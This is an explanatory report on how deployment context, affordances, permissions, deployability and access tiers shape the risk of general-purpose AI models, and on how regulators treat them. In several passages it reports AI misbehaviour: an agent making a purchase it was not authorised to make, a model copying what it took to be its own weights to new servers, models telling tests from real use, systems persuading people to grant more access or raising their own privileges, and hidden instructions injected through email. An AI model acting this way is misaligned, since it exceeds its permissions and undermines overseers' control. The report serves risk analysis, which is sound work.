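# How deployment affects the risk of general-purpose AI, and how regulators take it into account

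## Why a model's abilities do not settle its risk

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many distinct tasks and that developers can build into many products. The best-known kind is the large language model, which generates text and computer code. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and the models of the French company Mistral. One such model may summarise contracts for a law firm, help a pupil with homework and write software for a bank, even if its developer had none of these customers in mind. How much harm a model can do depends both on its abilities and on how it is deployed: who can use it, which other software and equipment it can reach, what it has permission to do there, and how many people rely on it. Regulators in the European Union, China and the United States all consider these circumstances, in different ways and to different degrees.

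### Basic terms

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. People use it through an AI system, which combines the model with software, an interface, instructions and tools. ChatGPT is one such system, and *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a model (first GPT-3.5, later GPT-4) that works with a content filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) counts the weights and source code as the model and everything beyond them as part of the system, but adds that there is no common distinction between the two.

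The EU's AI Act, as worded on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops a model or system and puts it on the market, while a deployer uses a system in its own work. A hospital that buys a chatbot for its patients is a deployer, and the company that sold the chatbot is a provider. If that company built the chatbot on another company's model, both companies are providers. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes at home is neither a provider nor a deployer.

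A capability is what a model can do when its users prompt and equip it well. A propensity is what it tends to do, such as inventing facts or showing bias. A model may be able to give the right dose of a medicine and still tend to make one up when the question is vague. A safeguard is a measure that makes harmful use or behaviour less likely, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its outputs or monitoring its users. Some safeguards are part of the system rather than the model, so two products that use the same model can differ considerably in how well their makers have protected them.

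The AI Act and most safety engineering define risk as a combination of the probability that a harm occurs and the severity of that harm. Severity can be measured in deaths, injuries or money. Both probability and severity depend on more than the model. The probability depends partly on whether anybody catches a mistake, and the severity depends on what the mistake causes.

### One model, three uses

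In a hypothetical example, a model gets one answer in a hundred seriously wrong and, unrealistically, does so at the same rate in every kind of work. Three systems each use a thousand of the model's answers a day, so each receives ten seriously wrong answers a day.

The first system drafts emails for a company's customer service, and a clerk reads every draft before sending it. If the system makes ten mistakes a day and the clerk catches nine, one bad email goes out. It might give a wrong delivery date, in which case the customer complains and the company apologises. Safety engineers call this arrangement a human in the loop, which Gipiškis and colleagues define as a person influencing most or all of the system's decisions for as long as it runs.

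Next, a clinic uses the same model in a chat window to answer patients directly, and nobody checks the answers first. All ten mistakes now reach someone, ten times as many as before. The severity also rises, because a wrong dose can injure or kill. The model's propensity to invent facts, which was a nuisance to the clerk, is now the main danger. Some patients ignore the advice or check with a doctor, so suppose that only one mistake in ten injures anybody. That is still one injured patient a day. The fraction depends mostly on how ill the patients are and whether they have anyone else to ask, rather than on the model.

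Finally, at a water-treatment plant, the model sends commands that adjust the pumps and chemical dosing. Suppose the plant has automatic limits on every dose and an operator on watch, so that only one bad command in ten thousand gets through. With ten bad commands a day, an accident happens once in a thousand days, or a little under three years. By probability alone, the plant looks like the safest of the three. But one accident reaches everybody who drinks the water. If it makes 5,000 people ill, the long-run average is five people a day, compared with one at the clinic. The plant is also a better target for attackers. An attacker who slips hidden instructions into the email system gets a strange draft that the clerk will probably delete, but at the plant the same instructions may give the attacker access to the pumps.

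The average also does not show that the patients are harmed one at a time, while the town falls ill all at once. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) surveys how other industries limit risk and finds that many regulators set separate limits for the death of an individual and the death of many people in a single event. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers both kinds of case, since it includes the death of one person and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

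The model would have scored the same on a laboratory test before each of the three uses. A more capable model is also not necessarily safer. Greater accuracy means fewer mistakes, but Heim and Koessler expect people to use a more capable model more widely and rely on it more, which makes its failures more serious. In 2024 they thought there was too little data to say which effect was larger.

### Regulating by intended use

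Product-safety law deals with such differences by requiring manufacturers to state what a product is for, assess the hazards of that use, and show that they have dealt with them. This suits a lift or a pacemaker. The Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law similarly sorted uses of AI into levels of risk, and the AI Act still treats AI systems this way. A system is high-risk if its use appears on a list of sensitive uses. It is also high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo an outside safety assessment. Both routes depend on the system's "intended purpose", which is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. An email drafter and a plant controller can therefore fall into different classes even if they run on the same model.

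Older kinds of AI fitted the scheme well enough because their purpose came first. A developer who wanted to predict one outcome, such as whether a machine part would fail, collected past observations with their outcomes and trained a model on them. Gipiškis and colleagues contrast this with how a general-purpose model is made. Its developer first trains it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, mostly from the internet, though hardly anybody wants those predictions for their own sake. Further training turns it into, say, a useful conversation partner. Other firms then connect to it, add instructions and safety components, and sell the result for their own purposes. The use is decided last, often by a different company from the one that made the model. Some systems stay general even then, and each user decides what they are for.

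The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat high-risk uses as intended, and the whole system as high-risk, if the provider presents the system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not help a provider whose advertising promotes the uses that the disclaimer rules out. Someone further down the supply chain who gives a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose may have to take on the provider's duties.

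This closes an obvious loophole, but it also means that a chatbot most people use for harmless tasks could count as high-risk because of what a few customers might do with it. The guidelines are a draft and would not be binding, and the duties for high-risk systems start only in December 2027 and August 2028. No wording about purpose can cover a model that a developer releases before anyone has built a system on it, because there is not yet a use to assess.

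### Regulating the model itself

European legislators responded by adding a separate chapter on general-purpose models to the 2021 proposal. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, last updated in October 2026, explains that the resulting law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

The usual starting point for measuring a model is training compute, the number of arithmetical operations that computers perform in training it. One Nvidia A100 chip, running for a week at its full rated speed, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models. Performing that many operations in a week would take about 53,000 such chips. Heim and Koessler give several reasons why the measure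 appealed to regulators. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and the company that rents out the chips can verify it without seeing the model. A developer that cuts compute to evade the rules generally gets a worse model. The measure also spares small firms, because a training run of 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million by Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate, and one of 10²⁶ about ten times as much.

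Nobody can count a model's users before its release, so Heim and Koessler exclude the number of users from the measures that could serve as a first, pre-release filter. They suggest using it later to complement compute. The law allows this, since the European Commission can also designate models by criteria such as their number of users or their access to tools.

One objection to regulating models at all is that general-purpose models, like electricity, have so many uses that their makers can neither foresee the consequences nor fairly be held responsible for them. Koessler and colleagues accept that the concern is valid but point out that courts face the same problem and do not hold people liable for everything they helped to cause. They argue that regulators should specify which effects a developer is responsible for. The case for including an effect is strongest where a single event could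 do enormous harm and no company between the developer and the user could bear the responsibility instead. By that reasoning, the developer's assessment should cover whether the model could help with a biological weapon. Discrimination in hiring, by contrast, depends heavily on how an employer uses the system, so Heim and Koessler want rules for that application in addition to any rules for the model.

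### From compute to capability to risk

Regulators who use compute to estimate a model's risk rely on a chain of inference. More compute tends to lower the model's loss, which measures its prediction errors in training. Lower loss tends to bring greater capabilities, which tend to bring greater risk. Compute is therefore a less direct indicator of risk than capability is. Koessler and colleagues (2024) called capability an imperfect proxy for risk and compute a very imperfect one.

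Errors accumulate along such a chain. Suppose, for illustration, that each of its three links had a correlation of 0.8, which is strong, and that each quantity affected only the next one, and did so linearly. Compute would then correlate with risk at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, and would account for roughly a quarter of the variation in risk. The true correlation for the last link is unknown, because nobody can yet measure risk reliably enough to calculate it.

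Training compute predicts a model's capability less well than it did when regulators first adopted it as a measure. Better algorithms now produce more capable models from the same number of operations. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that work after the main training run can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by five to twenty, although fine-tuning, the further training that forms part of this work, usually added only about one per cent to the computation. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from such later techniques, including letting a model use more computing power while it produces an answer. Whoever runs the model partly decides how much power it uses, so deployment also affects capability. Some abilities also appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly, and on a few tasks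 larger models have done worse than smaller ones.

Direct tests of capabilities avoid these problems but have others. They show only what testers manage to draw out of the model with the tools they give it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

Deployment matters mainly at the last link, between capability and risk, where the outcome depends on factors that a capability test does not measure. If a model can give real help with a cyberattack, for example, whether an attack follows depends on how many people want to carry one out, how skilled they already are, and whether they can get access to the model. The damage depends on the target's defences and on how well society copes with the failure of a hospital or a power grid. The same model may also help defenders find their weak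 points first.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A threshold is a value, set in advance, above which a developer must take additional measures. Thresholds for compute, capability and risk serve different purposes. Deployment matters least for compute thresholds, more for capability thresholds, and most for risk thresholds.

| Threshold | Example | Job | Where deployment enters |
|---|---|---|---|
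| Compute | Training used more than 10²⁵ operations | First filter, to find models that deserve a closer look | Nowhere |
| Capability | The model can give working instructions for acquiring a biological weapon | Trigger for further safety measures | Indirectly, through the tools that testers give the model |
| Risk | Release would raise the probability of a stated harm by more than a stated amount | In principle the best guide to when measures are necessary | Directly, in both probability and severity |

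Other industries use risk thresholds routinely. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Engineers can estimate such a figure because aircraft have one main use and a long record of accidents. General-purpose AI has neither. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments hold the intelligence on who might want to misuse them. Koessler and colleagues therefore proposed a compromise. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then trace how a model could lead to harm, and from this work out the level of capability at which the risk would become too great without further safeguards. Day-to-day decisions would depend mainly on that capability threshold, because testers can check capabilities with far less uncertainty than they can estimate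 risk.

The compromise works only if the middle step accounts for conditions outside the model, and in 2024 it mostly did not. Companies considered whether a capability could cause a catastrophe but paid little attention to how likely this was. Koessler and colleagues warned that thresholds set in this way can be too strict, for instance where malicious actors have no access to the model. A company can also underestimate the risk if it judges a model harmless on its own and customers later connect it to equipment that the assessment did not cover. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024, already provided for a broader approach by listing safeguards and "deployment contexts", alongside capabilities and estimates of risk, as bases for a threshold.

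## What deployment context and deployability mean

A company that wants to take deployment into account has to decide which facts about it to record. Research on loss of control, meaning situations in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system, provides a workable list. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, separates a system's intrinsic factors, its capabilities and propensities, from three extrinsic ones: deployment context, affordances and permissions. People can change all three extrinsic factors without retraining the model.

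### Context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues define a deployment context as the combination of a system's intended use and the specific environment in which it runs. An assessor needs to know both. For example, an army might use one system to transcribe archival documents and another to help select targets. The environment is the same, but a fault in the targeting system can kill people rather than just spoil a transcript.

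Affordances are the resources and opportunities through which a system can affect the world, such as an internet connection, the ability to run code or a link to other AI systems. Permissions authorise a system to use its capabilities through those affordances. To publish posts on a social media site, for example, a system needs both a connection to the site and permission to publish. A connected system may have permission only to read posts.

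Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction there would probably have severe effects and if the setting is so complex, or leaves so little time to respond, that one failure can set off others. A malfunction is not necessarily more likely in such a context. They initially list critical infrastructure, the armed forces and AI research itself, and they would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits or safeguards. The evidence behind the list is thin, since only twelve of the forty loss-of-control scenarios they reviewed were concrete enough to plot on a graph of severity and persistence. Two of those twelve concerned infrastructure and two the military, and all of them were imagined. The case for including infrastructure is stronger than the scenarios alone would make it, because American and European law already single out much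 the same sectors for protection.

"Permission" can mean what the operator has authorised or what the software allows, and software may allow actions that the operator has not authorised. Stix and colleagues mention a user who asked OpenAI's agent Operator only to find the cheapest option for a purchase. Operator bought the item, although OpenAI had trained it to ask before spending money. The agent had the affordance to make the purchase but not the authorisation, and the software did not stop it. *The Missing Boundary* (2026), a study of how autonomous agents get out of control, separates the two meanings by defining the set of actions an agent can take and the smaller set within it that the operator has authorised. Its experiments use the eight combinations of three conditions, each present or absent: pressure to finish the task, loss of the operator's prohibitions from the agent's working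 memory, and an opportunity to do something unsafe. An agent that has lost track of a prohibition has the same permissions as before but less information about their limits.

### Why the framework starts outside the model

Stix and colleagues agree that a framework based on capabilities and propensities would be intuitive and ideal. They set it aside because researchers do not know enough to build it.

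Researchers disagree about which capabilities a system would need to escape control. The *International AI Safety Report* and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models both list deception and a system's ability to copy itself and adapt. The report adds others, such as persuasion and skill in cyberattacks. Some of the Code's entries, such as a system's resistance to having its goals changed, describe behaviour rather than ability.

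Researchers who agree on a capability may still disagree about its parts. Some think autonomous replication and adaptation becomes dangerous only if a system can replicate itself, and others do not. In deceptive alignment, a system hides goals its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind's researchers first grouped this with other forms of deception and persuasion, and later treated it separately.

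Nobody knows how much of a capability is too much. Anthropic set one of its thresholds for AI research at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Google DeepMind set a comparable one at a substantial acceleration of AI progress over historical rates. These thresholds measure different things, and neither measures loss of control. Capabilities that are each below their thresholds might also be dangerous together, and companies' thresholds do not usually account for that.

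This argument concerns what policymakers can act on now. It does not show that extrinsic factors contribute more to risk than intrinsic ones, and Stix and colleagues offer their framework as a complement to work on capabilities. They expect limits on affordances and permissions to reduce risk, all else being equal, but do not estimate by how much.

### The same factors under other names

Bengio and colleagues give a similar list in the *International AI Safety Report*. They write that loss of control would require sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment in which the system has, or can gain, the opportunity to do harm. They consider criticality, access and permissions especially important features of that environment. Unlike a customer service chatbot, a system with access to cloud computing could create new computing resources or copy its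 own weights elsewhere. They took the three features from the *Playbook*, whose first author, Charlotte Stix, belonged to their writing group, so the agreement between the two documents is not independent support.

Bengio and colleagues use "access" to mean the resources and channels that a system can reach, which Stix and colleagues call affordances. In everyday speech, and in most debates about releasing models, "access" instead means people's ability to use a system, such as a subscriber's access to a chatbot. Millions of people may have access to a public chatbot that has no tools and can reach almost nothing itself. A program used to run a power grid can reach far more, even if only three engineers use it. "Affordance" is therefore a clearer word for what a system can reach, and "access control" for rules about who may use it.

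"Criticality" also has more than one meaning. Bengio and colleagues use it for the importance of the systems or processes with which an AI system interacts, such as an energy grid. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives the conventional meaning in safety engineering, where criticality depends on how severe the harm could be, how many people or systems are exposed to it, and how well anyone could control it once it began. If two controllers run equally important water supplies, they are equally critical in Bengio and colleagues' sense. But if operators can switch only one of them to manual in time, a safety engineer would rate the one they can't switch as more critical.

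The *Playbook* took the term "affordance" from earlier work at Apollo Research. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2024), Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues used it more broadly, to include the number of people a system interacts with and the guardrails around it.

| What an assessor wants to know | Stix and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues | Sharkey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
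| Where the system runs, and for what purpose | Deployment context | Deployment environment, which includes criticality | No single term |
| What the system can reach and act through | Affordances | Access | Available affordances |
| What the system may do | Permissions | Permissions | Guardrails, as part of affordances |
| How many people the system deals with | No separate term | No separate term | Extent of distribution, as part of affordances |
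| Which people may use the system | No separate term | No separate term | Deployment design |

The gaps in the two lower rows matter for general-purpose models. A framework for loss of control can be limited to one system and its surroundings, but a regulator also has to consider how many people use a model and who they are.

### Deployability

Deployment context describes an actual deployment, such as a system that doses chemicals at a particular plant. Deployability is how easily many actors could put a model to use in many settings. An open-weight model may be highly deployable in its first hour online, before anyone has built anything with it. A model that runs only on one dam's control hardware may have hardly any deployability, even if its deployment context is very dangerous.

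No AI law or official text on AI risk appears to define deployability, which is a software engineering term. eGovERA, an EU catalogue of software architecture, lists it as a requirement for IT systems and defines it as how easily and efficiently people can deploy and install an application on different platforms. The software-architecture site arc42 quotes a 2021 definition by Bass and colleagues, under which software is deployable if a team can deploy it, and withdraw it if it does not work as specified, within a predictable and acceptable amount of time and effort.

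Engineers regard deployability as a virtue, but for a risk assessor it can help or harm, because a model that is easy to deploy is easy for both a rural clinic and a fraudster to use. The two senses also differ on withdrawal. An open-weight model meets only half of the engineers' definition, because it is easy to install almost anywhere but its developer cannot recall the copies. Being unable to recall them increases the risk.

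This report breaks deployability into parts because a released model is not necessarily usable. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Release* that debates about open and closed models focus too much on whether a developer has made a model available and too little on whether people have the money, equipment and skill to use it. Much of what they describe fits into the four things an actor has to do with a model: obtain, run, adapt and connect it.

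Obtaining a model means downloading its weights or getting an account with a company that runs it. Licences, prices and identity checks can make this harder.

The largest models need a great deal of hardware to run. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which fill 810 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each. Handling the longest permitted input takes another 123 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs twelve of them. Solaiman and colleagues put the price of a chip at about $25,000 in early 2025, which comes to $300,000 before servers and electricity. They also list a price of $16 per million tokens (fragments of words) of output for using the same model on someone else's hardware. At that rate, $300,000 would buy nearly 19 billion tokens. Most people who could not afford to run the model themselves could therefore still use it. Smaller models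 trained to imitate large ones also need less hardware. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model of 8 billion parameters to imitate its much larger R1, and the smaller model could run on a personal computer.

Adapting a model means changing its behaviour for a new purpose, usually by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning all of Llama 3.1 405B takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, about four times as much as the weights occupy at two bytes each. Other methods use less memory by training only a small set of additional parameters, but the resulting model sometimes performs worse. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through an online service, so adapting a model does not always require access to its weights.

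Connecting a model means joining it to users, data and tools. A programming interface, or API, lets other software send requests to a model and use the answers. A good interface for end users lets people without technical skill use the model, including those who mean harm. Solaiman and colleagues give the example of deepfake apps, which put a simple interface on an image model. People have used these apps to make intimate pictures of others without their consent, and both the users and the victims have included minors.

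How easily someone can deploy a model depends on which of these steps is hardest for them. A student may download Llama in an afternoon but have no hardware to run it on. One person's work can remove an obstacle for everybody else, as the makers of the deepfake apps did, and falling hardware prices can do the same without any change to the model. A model's deployability therefore depends on the time and the market. It also doesn't determine how much control the provider keeps. A company that offers a model through an API can make it very easy to use and still monitor customers, limit their requests or block them, but it can't do this to a person who runs a copy at home.

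### Hard cases

Tool use seems to be both a capability and an affordance. Most simply, a web browser is an affordance and skill in using it is a capability. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish more precisely between three kinds of capability. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do with its current affordances. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do with further affordances that it could obtain from its present position. A system without an internet connection may thus have an absolute capability to browse the web but not a contextual one. To illustrate reachable capabilities, they suppose that GPT-4 cannot add two six-digit numbers on its own but can use a browser, so it could find an online calculator and add them that way.

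Philosophers make a related distinction between generic and specific capabilities. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) uses "Jian can hit a homerun" as an example of a generic claim and "Jian can hit a homerun on the next pitch" as an example of a specific one. Jian presumably keeps the generic ability even without a bat. A model that can use a payment tool likewise keeps that ability when no tool is present, so an assessor who tests the model without the tool learns little about what will happen when a customer adds one.

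The division is less clear in practice because tools often come with instructions. Sharkey and colleagues count prompts and searchable databases as part of the system and point out that both can give it new abilities. If a deployer adds the manual for a piece of hacking software to a system's instructions, the system may be able to carry out attacks that the model alone could not. Those attacks would depend on both the model's capability to learn from a manual and the deployer's choice to supply one. Additions like this change both what the system can reach and what it knows how to do, so they are a reason to repeat the capability tests.

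Some safeguards are in a model's weights and others are in the software around them. Sharkey and colleagues treat a trained habit of refusing harmful requests as a propensity of the system, but a filter that blocks the same requests as a limit on its affordances. This distinction sensibly describes where each safeguard sits, but for a risk assessment it matters more who can remove it. Customers of a hosted service cannot remove its filter, whereas anyone who has a model's weights can train away its refusals. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* warns that, once a developer has released a model, others can fine-tune it to bypass its built-in safeguards. A safeguard should therefore lower the assessed risk only in deployments where the people it restrains cannot remove it. The same refusal training may deserve considerable credit in a hosted chatbot and very little in a downloadable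 model.

It is harder to decide whether attackers are part of the deployment context. Stix and colleagues recognise that misuse and hostile inputs could cause a system to malfunction but leave the details outside their scope, so their framework doesn't settle the question. Attackers who break into someone else's system should be distinguished from those who use a model for their own ends. The first kind might target a bank's AI agent that can make transfers. The deployment includes the money within the agent's reach, which attracts thieves, and the incoming emails, through which they can send it hidden instructions. It doesn't include the thieves' greed, which existed before the bank installed the agent. An assessor has to estimate the threat from attackers separately and then consider what this deployment offers them.

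A criminal who runs a model on his own computer, by contrast, creates a deployment context that no provider intended and no deployer's risk assessment will describe. Deployability is the more useful concept here, because it determines how many people like him can create such contexts.

The two concepts also help explain why a weak model that controls a power station can pose more risk today than a very capable model that its developer keeps offline. Sharkey and colleagues observe that a system in cold storage, which nobody has loaded onto a computer, has no contextual or reachable capability to act as a chatbot, however great its absolute capability. The offline model therefore cannot make a mistake today, while the weak model could make one in running the power station, and its lack of ability adds to that danger.

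Over a year, the stored model can be at least as risky as the weak controller. Suppose, with invented figures, that the controller causes $2 million of damage in an average year, and that thieves have a 1 per cent chance each year of stealing the stored model, which would lead to $200 million of harm. The expected annual loss is then $2 million in both cases. The power station's owner can reduce the loss from the controller with better controls and an alert operator, and the developer can reduce the expected loss from theft with better security.

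A company may use a model internally for months before release. That is already a deployment, so the model is not "offline" during that time. Reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, noted that even if only the company used the model, it would still operate inside an organisation whose AI development affects the whole world. They examined harms including sabotage of code and research and worldwide disruption of Google's services. They judged that the deployment probably called for a high criticality rating, and criticised the company for providing no analysis of its own.

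### The case for giving deployment separate weight

The argument that an assessor should consider deployment in its own right, and not treat it as a footnote to capability, has four premises.

1. A model's output does harm only when it reaches a person or a machine. A wrong dose on a screen that nobody reads injures nobody.
2. The same model can reach different people and machines, with different authority over them, and the risk changes accordingly, as it did between the email drafter, the clinic and the water plant.
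3. A capability test cannot reveal which of these deployments will come about. Other people decide that, often later and for reasons unrelated to the model's abilities. Bengio and colleagues mention economic incentives, strategic pressure and the hope of a lasting advantage from early adoption. War may be another reason. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) puts forward separate hypotheses that such conflicts make people more likely to deploy misaligned systems, more likely to give them risky affordances, and less able to detect or limit the harm. The evidence for these links is thin, as the paper acknowledges, but each could hold without any change in what the models can do.
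4. Assessors can often find out about a deployment and change it. A hospital can list every database that it has connected to a chatbot, and disconnect one. Nobody can list everything the chatbot is able to do.

An assessor who records only capability therefore leaves out information that bears on the risk. The premises do not determine how much weight that information deserves, and Stix and colleagues deliberately give no probabilities. Experiments like those in *The Missing Boundary*, which vary an agent's opportunity to do something unsafe independently of other conditions, could supply estimates for particular tasks. The fourth premise is much weaker for an open-weight model, because its developer cannot list the deployments, let alone change them. An assessor then has to rely on deployability, which is a less precise guide.

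For some kinds of misuse, deployment only multiplies the harm a model can already do, so a model without the relevant capability poses no risk, however many users and tools it has. For example, a model with no knowledge of biology will not help anyone make a pathogen, even if millions of people download it. A regulator may therefore reasonably begin by asking whether the capability exists.

But a multiplier is not a minor factor. The area of a field depends on its width as much as on its length, and nobody would survey only the length. Nor does the multiplier account fit accidents. A simple estimate of the harm from a malfunctioning system is

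expected harm = actions × error rate × share of errors that nobody stops × damage per error.

Capability mainly affects the error rate, and the other terms depend mostly on the deployment. A better model might halve the errors, while moving a system from letters to electrical switchgear might multiply the damage per error by ten thousand. The weak controller at the power station is dangerous because it makes errors often and there is a lot it can damage. A scale that runs from weak and safe to strong and dangerous cannot represent that combination.

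If Heim and Koessler are right about how people respond to better models, capability and deployment tend to rise together. An assessor who assumes wide use because a model is capable, and then raises the risk estimate again for wide use, has counted the same fact twice. Assessors can avoid this by estimating deployment from separate evidence, such as contracts, connected tools and numbers of users.

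A more serious difficulty is that a sufficiently capable system might obtain affordances that nobody gave it. Sharkey and colleagues describe a system that can interact with the world only through a terminal where researchers talk to it. If it is capable enough, it might persuade them to connect it to the internet, so its reachable capabilities would be very large even though its contextual capabilities are small. Some affordances also lead to others. Stix and colleagues note that a system that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials could allocate itself more resources or extend its own privileges. They concede that future systems might persuade people to grant them more affordances and permissions, or get around the limits in ways that no one can yet foresee.

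By early 2026, there was some evidence that models had the necessary abilities. Bengio and colleagues report a laboratory study in which a model, given the opportunity, copied to new servers what it had been told were its own code and weights. They also found that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. Such findings go out of date quickly, because the length of task that AI agents could complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

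This objection shows that a system may be able to do more than a list of its present affordances suggests. The list is still useful, because what a system can obtain depends on where it starts. A model in cold storage cannot persuade anyone to give it more access, one behind a terminal has to persuade a researcher, and one that already holds cloud credentials may not need to persuade anybody. Sharkey and colleagues describe capability and affordances as orthogonal, meaning that either can vary without the other. They add that the two may become correlated in highly capable systems, which are more attractive to thieves and better able to copy themselves elsewhere. For such systems, an assessor should consider what each affordance could lead to as well as what it directly allows, and should rely less on the deployer's limits.

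## Who can use a model: restricted access, public services and open weights

Limits on a model's access and actions work only if someone can enforce them. A company that hosts a model can do so, but people who download the weights decide which limits to keep. Who gets a model, and in what form, therefore affects every later decision about its deployment.

### From vetted customers to downloadable weights

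Developers have long had options between publishing a model and keeping it private. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages over nine months, starting with the smallest version. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) treats this as the classic case of using time as a policy tool. Toby Shevlane later proposed structured access, in which people use a model through an interface that the developer controls, so the developer can set rules, watch for abuse and cut users off. Irene Solaiman described release as a gradient from models that nobody outside the company can use, through staged release, hosted services and downloadable weights, to fully open systems. Each step gives up some control in exchange for openness. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) credits Shevlane and Solaiman with rejecting the idea that models must be either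 open or closed, along with Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, who recommended staged or gated access for the most capable models.

Providers of advanced models now mostly choose between selling to vetted customers, running a service for the public, and letting anyone download the weights. The choice determines what control they keep over the model once people are using it.

| Lever | Vetted customers | Public hosted service | Downloadable weights |
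|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Documents, background checks, evidence of past work | Usually an account and a means of payment | At most a form before the first download |
| Monitoring | Yes, of named people | Yes, of accounts | None |
| Rate limits | Yes, and often a cap on users | Yes | None, apart from the user's own hardware |
| Updates | Reach everyone at once | Reach everyone at once | Reach only those who install them |
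| Withdrawal | From one customer or all | From one account or all, though a banned user may return under another name | Impossible |

### One model under two access regimes

On 9 November 2026 the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Mythos is available only to users who have passed a verification programme for either cybersecurity or the life sciences. Both versions cost the same, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

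Fable's safeguards include classifiers, which are programs that decide which requests the model may answer. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), they block most biological research and high-risk cybersecurity work. Such cybersecurity work includes penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weak points) and writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). When a classifier blocks a request, another Claude model answers instead: Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology.

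In early tests, Fable 5.2 produced about 55 per cent fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with falls of about 60 per cent in cybersecurity and 40 per cent in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The number of blocks alone cannot confirm this, because it falls if a classifier raises fewer false alarms or misses more attacks.

The classifiers restrict a considerable ability to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic tested whether its models could rediscover 1,829 vulnerabilities that others had published. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6 per cent and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 81.3 per cent, a difference of about 150 vulnerabilities. Because Fable has the same weights as Mythos, the difference in risk between them comes from the classifiers and from who is allowed to bypass them.

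Anthropic's enterprise customers can also use Mythos 5.2 for one defensive task, scanning code for vulnerabilities, through a product called Claude Security. They do not have to join the cybersecurity programme for this.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains the reason for tiers of access. The skills that let a security team find and repair a flaw also let a criminal exploit it, so a filter strict enough for the public hinders the people who defend computer systems.

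### What the levers do

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated in October 2026, sets out the conditions for three tiers of vetted access. The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers work such as responding to attacks and analysing malicious software. Individuals can apply with government photo identification, and Anthropic may ask them for a live selfie. Red Team Access allows authorised attacks and the development of offensive tools. It is only for organisations, with up to 75 users each. They must attest to background checks and company-controlled devices, and show evidence of their experience. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews each application for it together with the US government and allows up to 25 users. Anthropic forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities in every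 tier.

Identity checks lower risk by keeping out people with a bad record and deterring some others, since the police can more easily find a person who has shown a passport. They also make the other controls more effective, including account closure, because an anonymous user can open a new account within minutes of the provider closing the old one.

In June 2026, a few days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government barred foreign users from them. Techzine reported that the company had no immediate way to verify who its users were, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

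Monitoring can reveal misuse that no single request would show, but it reduces harm only if someone reads the warning and acts in time. Asking how a hospital's login software works is innocent, as is asking how to write a polite email from an IT department. If both requests come from one account, followed by a request for a copy of the hospital's login page, the provider has reason to look more closely. Anthropic requires participants in its programme to let it retain their data for this monitoring, with exceptions for some organisations' internal work.

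A rate limit restricts how much an account can use a model in a given period. Suppose one attempt in a thousand gets past a filter. An attacker limited to a hundred requests a day will succeed about once in ten days, while an attacker with no limit could send ten thousand requests in an hour and succeed about ten times. An attacker could get around much of the limit with fifty false accounts, so rate limits also depend on identity checks. A cap on users within an organisation reduces the number of accounts that an outsider could steal.

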